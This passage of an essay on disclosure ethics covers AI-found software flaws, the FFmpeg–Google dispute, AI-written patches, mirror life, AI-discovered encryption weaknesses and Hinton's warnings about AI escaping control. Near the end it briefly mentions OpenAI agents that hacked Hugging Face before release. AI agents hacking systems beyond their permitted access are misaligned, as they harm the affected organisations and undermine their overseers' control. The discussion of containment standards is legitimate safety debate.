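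Young's account is vague about how much each person has to do. Most people take part in many harmful processes, and she accepted that they can't work on all of them. A critic could reasonably decide to spend their time on warnings about AI and leave sweatshops to others.

### The researcher inside the company

An employee who studies the company's product is more like the trial's staff. Suppose a researcher reads users' conversations and finds that a chatbot encourages people with eating disorders to skip meals. The users can't see this pattern because each knows only their own conversations, but the researcher can measure how often it happens and may be able to test a change.

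Partial entrustment might also apply, even though the researcher has never met the users. Richardson and Cho developed this argument for scientists who study stored blood or tissue that someone else collected. The donors allowed the collector to share their samples, and when the collector passes on that permission, the responsibilities that came with it pass on too. The scientist's duty is usually weaker than the collector's, because the scientist has no personal relationship with the donors and contacting them is harder. *Taking it to the bank* raises a similar concern about the strength of this duty.

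Richardson and Cho's argument doesn't require formal consent or any belief that one is entrusting something. It may therefore apply to chatbot users, some of whom describe their illnesses in detail, even though they haven't let anyone touch their bodies and most haven't read the terms they accepted. A company that relies on a click as permission to read about someone's eating disorder can't easily claim that the click gave it no responsibilities. The argument doesn't help a job applicant whom an employer's model has unfairly rejected if she never gave the company permission to study her, so her claim would have to depend on the harm the model did.

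Inside researchers therefore owe more than outside critics, but not the whole remedy. Richardson and Cho say scientists are obliged to do their part in a suitable process, which may mean asking the tissue bank to contact the donor. The chatbot researcher's part would be to report the pattern with evidence, explain any fix they know about and help test it. Managers normally decide whether to retrain the chatbot or take it offline. If they refuse to do either, the researcher can keep pressing them but can't owe users a change that only the managers can make.

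## Software flaws: report or repair

People who find security flaws in software often work outside the company that made it. For more than twenty years, they have customarily used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker about the flaw privately and publishes it only after a fix or a deadline. The maker repairs the flaw. The red-team analogy in the June 2026 thread relied on a similar division of work. But AI tools now find flaws much faster than people can fix them, and some volunteers who maintain free software have started asking finders for repairs as well as reports.

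### How finders and makers divided the work

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out who does what at each stage. The software's maker, or "vendor", prepares the patch, a code change that removes the flaw. The person who reported the flaw confirms that the patch works. The finder, who is often also the reporter, has no other job during the repair.

Early proposals gave the maker time limits. Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure*, drafted a procedure for the body that sets internet standards. Makers were to acknowledge a report within seven days, give a detailed response within ten, update the reporter every week and try to resolve the problem within 30 days, according to eWeek's *Proposal Calls for Quick Response to Flaw Discoveries*. Some researchers preferred "full disclosure", in which the finder makes everything public at once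 (Linux Today, *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*). This lets users protect themselves immediately but gives attackers the same information.

Google's experience shows why finders wanted a deadline. For over a decade, its researchers let makers decide when to publish. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team now gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they meet the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. Google (2015) extended the 90-day deadline to the rest of the company and called it a middle-of-the-road choice. By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline, and only 95 had become public without a fix.

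Google mainly argues that secrecy protects users less than it seems to, because attackers often find the same flaws independently. If only the finder and the maker knew about a flaw, the maker could take its time fixing it. The deadline also gives some force to a warning that comes without a fix, since the maker can't put off the repair forever.

Some of the speed may come from delaying other repairs. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers deal with its reports before reports that have no deadline. The Zero-Day Initiative had cut its deadline from 180 days to 120. In eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, one of its managers said deadlines gave makers an extra push, and Microsoft replied that faster is not always better.

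Nobody expected finders to write the patch, mainly because they usually couldn't. Many companies keep their source code secret, so an outsider who can make a program fail may never see the faulty code. Even someone who worked out a repair could not send it to the company's customers. The maker also knows more about what else depends on the code. Project Zero often suggests patches, but it has seen makers release first patches that were incomplete or introduced another flaw, and outsiders would probably make such mistakes at least as often.

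Requiring a patch could also reduce the number of warnings. CERT/CC lists staying quiet and publishing immediately among a finder's options. Someone who had to spend a week on a repair before anyone would read the report might well choose one of those.

Some of these reasons are weaker for open-source software, which anyone can read and change. A finder can write and submit a patch, and the maker may be a volunteer who earns nothing from the program. CERT/CC's definition of a vendor still includes such volunteers, since it covers both a student who puts a free app in a store and a multinational with thousands of developers. That definition makes sense for deciding whom to tell about a flaw, but it is less helpful for deciding who owes the repair, because the student has so much less time and money.

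### FFmpeg and Google

FFmpeg is free software for playing and converting video and sound. Rudra (2025) explains in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* that Chrome, Firefox and YouTube all use it, and that volunteers write nearly all of it.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it would publicly name the project and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw, and say when the deadline ran out. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wrote that a fix often takes a long time to reach users because other companies have to build it into their own products first. Early notice would let those companies watch for the fix. The trial also covered Big Sleep, an AI flaw-finding tool that Project Zero had developed with Google DeepMind.

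A few weeks later Michael Niedermayer, an FFmpeg developer, told his colleagues that a surge of reports was one reason their next release was late. In *fuzzer and security issues*, Niedermayer (2025) listed 17 open security flaws from an automated testing service, several of which already had fixes. He noted that some reports now came entirely from AI and asked for help with the repairs.

The quarrel became public in late October. Big Sleep had found a flaw in FFmpeg's code for decoding video from the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. FFmpeg's developers patched it but called the report "CVE slop" (CVE is a public catalogue of software flaws). They asked on X whether it was fair for "trillion-dollar corporations" to run AI on people's hobby code and expect volunteers to fix the flaws. PiunikaWeb quotes a ruder post that ended "just submit a patch". A headline repeated in Slashdot's *FFmpeg To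 Google* summarized their position as "Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs".

The report was more serious than the game's age makes it sound. An attacker can choose which kind of file to send, so even people who have never heard of *Rebel Assault II* could receive a malicious video in its format. But most of the flaws Google reported to FFmpeg that summer were of low or medium severity, according to PiunikaWeb. The developers' best complaint was that a public deadline can push a minor repair ahead of work that would help users more.

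Google had a reasonable case too. The flaw existed before Big Sleep found it, and attackers with similar tools could also find it. The early announcements contained no technical details, and Willis called them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He conceded that they might be a nuisance for makers whose software nobody else builds into products. But many products include FFmpeg, so the reason for the trial applied to it.

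Google and FFmpeg had divided the work in the same way for years, with Google finding bugs and FFmpeg's developers fixing them. Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014), in *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes*, describe how Google fed the program huge numbers of slightly altered files, on up to 2,000 processor cores, to see which ones made it fail. Niedermayer submitted the first fix in January 2012. Two years later FFmpeg had incorporated 1,120 fixes for bugs the two Google engineers had found. Only some of the bugs were security flaws. The engineers thanked the developers for their hard work on the fixes.

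The number of Big Sleep's reports can't explain the quarrel, because by August 2025 it had reported only about 20 flaws, spread over several projects. One difference is that the earlier engineers had contacted Niedermayer and worked with him over many rounds of testing. In 2025 Google was publicly announcing each report with a date attached, and an AI tool was doing more of the finding. But the 2014 post is Google's account, and some of the volunteers may have resented the work even then.

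The strongest reason for Google to help with repairs is that it makes money from products that use FFmpeg and can easily afford to. Google's reason would be just as strong if a student had found the flaw. The student would owe FFmpeg a careful report, and perhaps a patch if they had one, but nobody would expect them to pay for an engineer. The volunteers' demand was therefore fair to make of Google, but it would be a poor rule for finders in general. Other large users had the same reason to help, but TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* reports that many had resisted giving any money.

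The volunteers arguably didn't owe anyone a repair either. FFmpeg's licence, like most open-source licences, disclaims any warranty. If they had not fixed the decoder, publishing the flaw would still have been useful, because companies that build FFmpeg into their products can leave out decoders they don't need.

But warnings can drive away the people who can act on them. Nick Wellnhofer maintained libxml2, a library in all the major web browsers, and resigned because he could not keep up with security reports that nobody paid him to handle. Each report may have been worth sending, but because of their combined load the project lost the person who understood it best, and new maintainers need time to learn the code before they can repair anything.

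### Thousands of reports

Larger efforts followed the Big Sleep reports. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. The table compares its May dashboard with the version Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

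| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a known patch doubled, but the number without one tripled.

The situation is probably better than the table suggests. Maintainers normally had 90 days before Anthropic published a flaw, so many of the later reports were still within their deadline in November. Some maintainers also ship a fix without announcing it, so Anthropic has to scan for the patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from the November totals. This made some totals lower than October's, so the change since May does not equal the number of new reports.

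Some of the 4,458 may not be flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without having an outside security firm check them first, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed as real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that matter so little in practice that maintainers are unlikely to fix them.

Anthropic also has a backlog. By November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible software flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Many confirmed flaws were still unreported. Reporting a flaw carefully takes human work even when a model finds it.

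Repairs go faster when the same organisation both finds and fixes the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that businesses used another of the company's models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The businesses could also assign paid staff and install the patches without asking anyone.

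### What maintainers want

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations. He stopped offering rewards for reports of flaws on 1 February 2026, after people sent in AI-written reports describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. The reports then improved, but so many good ones arrived that they became a problem too. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, told a technical meeting in October that such reports were "easy to generate" and hard to process, and that they "rarely contain fixes".

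He also said that assessing a report takes hours or days, that better reports take longer, and that the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw. If so, a patch would save him only the smaller part of the work, since he spends most of his time working out whether an attacker could exploit the apparent flaw.

Stenberg quoted an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. An engineer spending half an hour on each would need 1,780 hours to review them, roughly a year's work. The company put the cost of that review at $128,000, not including any fixes.

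Other maintainers find the repair harder. In a November post, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), Wolf and Cochran of GitHub, a site where developers share code, describe a trial in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. A Taiwanese news story, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), quotes a maintainer of one of the projects, Netty, who said the bottleneck was no longer finding flaws but fixing them, which depended on maintainers' limited time.

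In the trial, a Microsoft model did the first scan, and GitHub's staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed that each flaw was real and proposed a fix for it, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases.

That rate is much higher than Anthropic's 12%, but the comparison isn't a fair test of whether including a fix helps. All six projects had received money from a GitHub security fund, and people had checked every report. Anthropic also includes possible patches with some of its reports. To learn how much the fixes mattered, GitHub would have to send some maintainers equally well-checked reports without fixes.

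Jeremy Stanley, who helps handle security reports for several open-source projects, wrote in a July mailing-list post, *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026), that reports used to come from people who had run into a problem while using the software. Most now come from people who don't use it and have little idea how it is supposed to work. He wanted more people to take on boring routine maintenance so that experienced members would have time to assess the reports, and he didn't want "an outside consultant telling us what to fix and how". A company could help with that maintenance even if it had found no flaws.

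### A pace that maintainers can sustain

Anthropic has accepted some of the duties that maintainers want finders to take on. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a possible patch when its tools produce one and it has access to the source code. It labels where the patch came from and offers to help finish it. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down, and it tries to agree on a pace that maintainers can sustain before sending a project large numbers of reports.

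The same policy shortens the deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a patch comes out. It still generally waits 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, and the agreed pace doesn't apply. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for more time, usually 14 days, or seven if attackers are using the flaw.

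One good reason to hurry is that models that help defenders find flaws will also help attackers find and use them, so a flaw that once might have stayed hidden for years may now be dangerous within weeks. But shorter deadlines make the agreement about pace much more important. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Suppose one volunteer repairs serious flaws one at a time at that rate and receives six reports on the same day. The volunteer could finish all six within 90 days but only two within 30, and a 14-day extension would allow time for only one more.

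So a finder who has no patch can still make the repair easier by sending the six reports two weeks apart. But the later flaws then stay unreported for longer, and the maintainer can't repair or work around a flaw they don't know about. It would make sense to send the most dangerous ones first and tell the maintainer roughly how many are coming.

### Whether requiring a fix would help

AI can both find flaws and write patches, so finders might no longer have the excuse that repairs are too much work. In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password tested the quality of AI-written patches for six flaws in open-source programs (*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 2026). Each flaw needed changes in several parts of the code. The researchers chose recently published flaws so that the models would be unlikely to have seen the fixes in their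 training data.

They gave the job to two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each model attempted each flaw 540 times, with different settings and instructions, for a total of 6,480 patches. Some instructions correctly described the cause and the best repair, and others were deliberately wrong, since real reports can be wrong too. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have searched for the official fix, and analysed the other 6,080.

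| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour in other ways | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a clean fix more than 67% of the time. Accurate guidance raised the rate of clean fixes to only 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. More than a third of the successful patches were fragile. They blocked the known exploit but left the underlying weakness in the code, where an attacker might reach it by another route.

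These figures don't show how often AI patches fail in general. The researchers chose six hard repairs, and results varied a lot among them. They used the models' default effort settings and capped spending on each attempt, and after publication they acknowledged feedback that these settings and limits might have held the models back. Both companies have since released stronger models. A finder who uses the best current model, tests its patches thoroughly and has an expert review them should do considerably better.

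Even so, a rule that every report must include a fix would screen out some of the people maintainers most want to hear from. A careful reporter who could prove the flaw but didn't trust the patch would have to keep quiet. Each attempt in the study cost between $2 and $3, so a careless reporter could meet the requirement by attaching whatever a model produced.

Unreliable patches can also add to the maintainer's work. Suppose assessing a report takes four hours and writing the fix takes one, which roughly matches Stenberg's description. Without a patch, the job takes five hours. If the reporter attaches one, the maintainer spends half an hour checking it and, if it is wrong, still has to write the fix. If 26% of patches are right, the average job takes about 5 hours and 14 minutes. Patches save time only if more than half of them are right.

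But the same unreliable patches save time when the repair is difficult. If writing the fix takes ten hours instead of one, the whole job takes 14 hours without a patch and just under 12 with them. This assumes that the maintainer can still recognise a bad patch in half an hour, which becomes less likely as the repair gets more complicated. A bad patch that passes inspection can be worse than no patch, as with light cigarettes.

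Maintainers might do better to ask for a test that anyone can run, which fails while the flaw is present and passes once it is fixed. Such a test is evidence that the flaw exists, so it would shorten the assessment, which takes most of Stenberg's time. It would also expose patches that don't work at all, though it could miss fragile ones. Stenberg counts the ability to produce demonstrations and test cases among the improvements AI tools have brought. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password that people should verify patches by running them, not just by reading them, and should keep experts as the final reviewers.

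### A duty for companies that sell the product

European Union law includes a duty to share repairs, but the duty falls on manufacturers. Under Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, a manufacturer that identifies a flaw in a component of its product must report the flaw to whoever makes or maintains the component, even if the component is open source. The manufacturer must also address the flaw in its own product. If it has developed a software or hardware change to do so, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the component's maintainer.

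This part of the Act is due to apply from 11 December 2027. Another part, in force since 11 September 2026, requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours.

Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a program its product contains to report the flaw and repair it, because its customers depend on the product and it earns money from them. A researcher who finds the flaw but sells no product containing the program has neither duty under the article. The article also prevents some waste, since without it ten companies could each repair the same open-source component privately while its maintainer and everyone else who used it still had the flaw.

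This may help the maintainer less than it seems. A manufacturer can deal with a flaw by switching off the affected feature, and may then have no code to share. A change that works in one company's product may not suit the general version, and the article doesn't require the company to adapt it or pay the maintainer to review it. Volunteers who don't supply their software commercially are mostly outside the Act, so it doesn't oblige them to accept a change or produce their own.

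This law might have changed the FFmpeg dispute only slightly. If Google found a flaw in a part of FFmpeg that it ships in Chrome, it would have to repair Chrome and send the volunteers any code it had written. But the disputed flaw was in a decoder for a 1995 game, which a browser has little use for. If Chrome left that decoder out, Google would have nothing to repair in its own product, and the volunteers might again receive a report without a patch.

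## Mirror life and encryption: hazards that publicity can worsen

People who find software flaws usually keep them private at first, because attackers read public warnings too. That is the strongest reason to want a mitigation before a warning. If a warning teaches people how to do harm before anyone can protect the victims, the finder may cause the harm they hoped to prevent.

Publicity would not have worsened most of the hazards discussed so far. Nobody could use Doll and Hill's figures to give someone lung cancer, and photographs of Columbia would not have enlarged the hole in its wing. But someone who learns that a common lock opens with a paper clip can burgle a house that night, while the owner may need a week to get a new lock.

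### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be detailed, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which the facts are already public but a warning draws an attacker's attention to the ones worth pursuing. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

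The idea is easy to abuse, because anyone with an embarrassing secret can call it an information hazard. One test is whether the information would be more useful to people who want to cause the harm or to people who want to avoid it. When DuPont kept quiet about PFOA reaching a worker's baby, it withheld information that other pregnant workers could have used, and nobody was seeking that information to poison people.

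Silence also works only until someone else makes the same discovery, and it can attract attention. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the subject is valuable.

Even a real information hazard rarely justifies telling nobody. Someone who discovers that a paper clip can open a lock can tell the manufacturer, who can design a better lock before burglars learn the trick. Somebody should have a remedy ready before the public announcement, but it doesn't have to be the discoverer, who may not know how to make locks.

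Finders should also be wary of deciding alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose five researchers independently discover something that would be better kept secret, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 41%. Talking to the others first reduces this risk, though a group can also persuade itself to stay silent for too long.

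### The mirror-life warning

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A few researchers hoped to build a whole mirror cell.

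In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The group thought that making mirror bacteria would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. But people, animals and plants defend themselves against bacteria partly by recognising the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might get past many of those defences. The scientists feared fatal infections in many species and an irreversible spread through the wild.

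The scientists did not think countermeasures would be good enough. Drugs might save some patients, but nobody could treat every wild animal and plant. They were also unwilling to rely on safeguards built into the organism to keep it from surviving outside a laboratory. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than they thought. They asked funders to make clear that they would not pay for such work, and they asked other scientists to check the findings. They did not ask chemists to stop making mirror-image molecules.

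The 38 scientists had no way to make mirror bacteria safe, so their remedy was not to build them. This remedy is unusually easy to adopt because nobody depends on an organism that doesn't exist. But it has to be public, because researchers anywhere might start a project without knowing the danger, and a private letter would reach only the ones the scientists had thought of.

The risk that the 2024 warning would give someone a harmful idea was also fairly small. Scientists had discussed mirror cells openly for years, and in 2010 *Wired* had published an article about whether they could kill everyone. A terrorist who read the warning would have learned of something that the world's best laboratories could not yet make. The risk isn't zero, since a government could fund a long project, but governments could have learned of the idea from the earlier public discussion.

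Waiting for a countermeasure would probably have made things worse. Developing one could have taken many years, during which more laboratories would have invested money and careers in mirror cells. Some of the research needed might also have made mirror cells easier to build.

### Objections and what followed

Some biologists thought the warning premature, since mirror bacteria may be several decades away and might be too feeble to survive. The scientists who issued the warning had considered that possibility and were not reassured. Their argument holds even if the danger is uncertain, because the harm would be permanent and the world would lose little by waiting. It would lose more if the restrictions spread to harmless research. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, raised this concern in *Nature* in 2025 and pointed to the possible benefits for medicine.

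The disagreement is now largely about which steps towards a mirror bacterium to prohibit. Almost nobody defends making one, but some of the steps would be useful for other purposes. Prohibiting only the last step may come too late, while prohibiting the first could deprive patients of new drugs. The people who identified the hazard can contribute to that decision, but so can chemists who disagree with them and patients who might need the drugs.

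Scientists discussed mirror life in 2025 at meetings in Asilomar, California, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and in Manchester. An ethics committee that advises UNESCO recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating it. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, included mirror life among the threats in its annual statement and noted that countries still had no plan to deal with it.

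That is a lot of progress for a hazard nobody has created, but it depends mostly on researchers' goodwill. Unlike a software patch, which keeps working after its author loses interest, a decision not to build something has to hold every year in every country with the necessary skills, including among scientists who were at school when the warning came out. Laws and funding rules would help, and only governments and funders can make them.

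### A weakness in encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that would take an attacker too long to solve. Cryptographers have long known that a large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so they designed "post-quantum" methods that rely on different problems. NIST published the first finished standards for these methods in 2024, and companies expected to have years to install them.

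On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

The companies told the US government first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to officials since the summer. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government communications, and a federal centre that tests AI models. They believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, but they had not done so.

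On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, and judged there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the faster move the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief publicly called the discovery new and valid.

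Neither the companies nor the government named the affected methods. The companies also did not disclose how or exactly when they found the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Anthropic had been more open about weaknesses that put nobody at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, which outside experts judged impractical to exploit.

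### Whether secrecy helped

The warning could leave out the details because a replacement already existed. Users who hear that their encryption may be unsafe can switch without knowing the specific flaw. Cryptographers had developed the replacement years earlier to guard against quantum computers, so the AI companies did not have to invent anything.

But the silence did harm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who knew the facts couldn't discuss them, leaving everyone else to work from hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affected RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, the two main methods on the web. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, recounts rumours that banks were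 days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin's price plunged. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that one US official told reporters that "people don't need to hoard food".

Soghoian also worries that frightened companies will replace their encryption too quickly and knock out important systems. A company that knew which method was weak could replace that one first and take more care over the rest.

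The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the flagged methods that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If he could infer this in a day or two, so could a foreign intelligence service. A mitigation can therefore be an information hazard too, because people can often guess the weakness from the fix.

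An invented example shows when a vague public warning reduces risk. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding a weakness by themselves. If the finders tell only a few officials, replacing the encryption takes 24 months, and attackers have about a 38% chance of finding the weakness before then. A public warning might cut the work to 12 months by getting more companies to start. But if learning that a weakness exists doubles the attackers' monthly chance, their overall chance is about 39%, so the warning doesn't reduce the risk. If their monthly chance rises only to 3%, their overall chance falls to 31%.

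The real numbers are unknown, but the example omits another advantage of an early warning. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, according to the NSA advisory quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). New encryption can't protect messages that have already been copied, so each month of delay exposes more secrets even if no attack works yet.

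### The reported request to stop looking

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but could not establish whether every company agreed. The agency has since disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement defended the research and did not mention a pause.

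There is a good argument for pausing the search for new hazards until somebody has dealt with the known ones. Organisations need years to replace their encryption, while a laboratory with a good model may need only weeks to find the next weakness. Spies could also steal each new result, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared theft by China.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, rejects this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to assess a discovery and prepare mitigations, but distinguishes it from slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.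 Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Her argument is strongest for research on the post-quantum standards that will replace the old encryption methods. The world is about to rely on these standards, so now is the best time to find out whether they have faults. Her argument is weaker for research on the old methods, at least where users already know they must replace them. Turning a known weakness in those methods into a working attack would help thieves more than defenders, although it might persuade slow companies to switch. Pausing only that work would lose little, and might gain some time if foreign laboratories are well behind.

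### Whom to tell, how much and when

| | Mirror life | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard exist yet? | No | Yes, in systems that people use every day |
| What is the remedy? | Not building it | Post-quantum encryption |
| Who has to carry it out? | Researchers, funders and governments | Everyone who runs an affected system |
| Who heard first? | The public, through a journal | The US government |
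| What did the finders hold back? | Nothing they announced | The affected methods, the attacks and exact dates |

The researchers who identified the mirror-life hazard owed an early public warning, because the people who most needed it were scientists who might otherwise build the organism out of curiosity. They had to give enough evidence for others to test the argument, without giving more help with construction than the argument required. They had about a decade to spare, so they could consult one another and experts in other fields before publishing.

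With encryption, the finders had reason to first tell the people who could organise its replacement. The NSA was an obvious choice but an awkward one, because an agency that breaks codes may want some weaknesses to remain. Soghoian points out that outsiders can't tell whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that had been found. He also notes that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. A finder can reduce this problem by telling several bodies with different interests, such as NIST, allied governments and the companies that run much of the internet.

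The public then needed enough information to act, including the advice to move and some idea of the urgency. It also needed a reason to believe the warning, because outsiders can't check a secret attack and have only the companies' word that it works and isn't an immediate threat. Confirmation from the British agency helped, and independent cryptographers could provide more if the companies let them examine the findings in confidence.

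Anthropic and OpenAI owe their own users safe systems, but they did not owe the world a new encryption method. They have promised to move their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They have not announced a date for publishing the weaknesses. People who report ordinary software flaws normally set a deadline for publication, but a 90-day deadline would be reckless when so many systems need replacing. The companies could still commit to a date for reviewing, with outside cryptographers, whether to keep the weaknesses secret.

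## Warnings of catastrophe from AI, and the duties of those who study it

Anthropic and OpenAI could tell people to replace their encryption because a replacement existed. People who warn that AI itself may escape human control have nothing comparable to offer. Some of the best known of them say so, which leaves them open to criticism from anyone who thinks a warning should come with a solution.

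### Hinton's warning

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind language models. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about its dangers. MIT Sloan reported that he said that month he wished he had "a nice, simple solution I could push". Fortune (2023) reported that he also said "I'm not sure there is a solution" and called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic". He offered no remedy with his warning, but he thought the danger was close enough that people ought to be working very hard to find one.

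By late 2026 Hinton had several proposals. In an interview on 6 October he argued that companies should have to prove an advanced AI system safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with new medicines. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, adds that he doesn't expect AI development to stop, because it is too useful and too profitable. A week later he and about 400 other scientists proposed a global organisation that would write containment standards for models capable of hacking and record failures (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026).

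He still has no technical remedy. In November he conceded that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*). He has suggested building AI that cares for people as a mother cares for a child, but Dataconomy notes that he couldn't say how to do it. He is more hopeful about finding a remedy than he was in 2023. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that people could still do many things but weren't putting in nearly enough effort.

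Hinton can reasonably propose an approval rule without knowing how to make AI safe. Under such a rule, the company has to find evidence that its product is safe before it may release it. But the rule wouldn't prevent damage that a model does before its release. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July did so before they would have needed a regulator's approval for sale, and the containment standards are meant for cases like that.

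Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called that figure "not grounded on science". "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," Huang said in September 2026. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a risk and not predicting anything specific, and that people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

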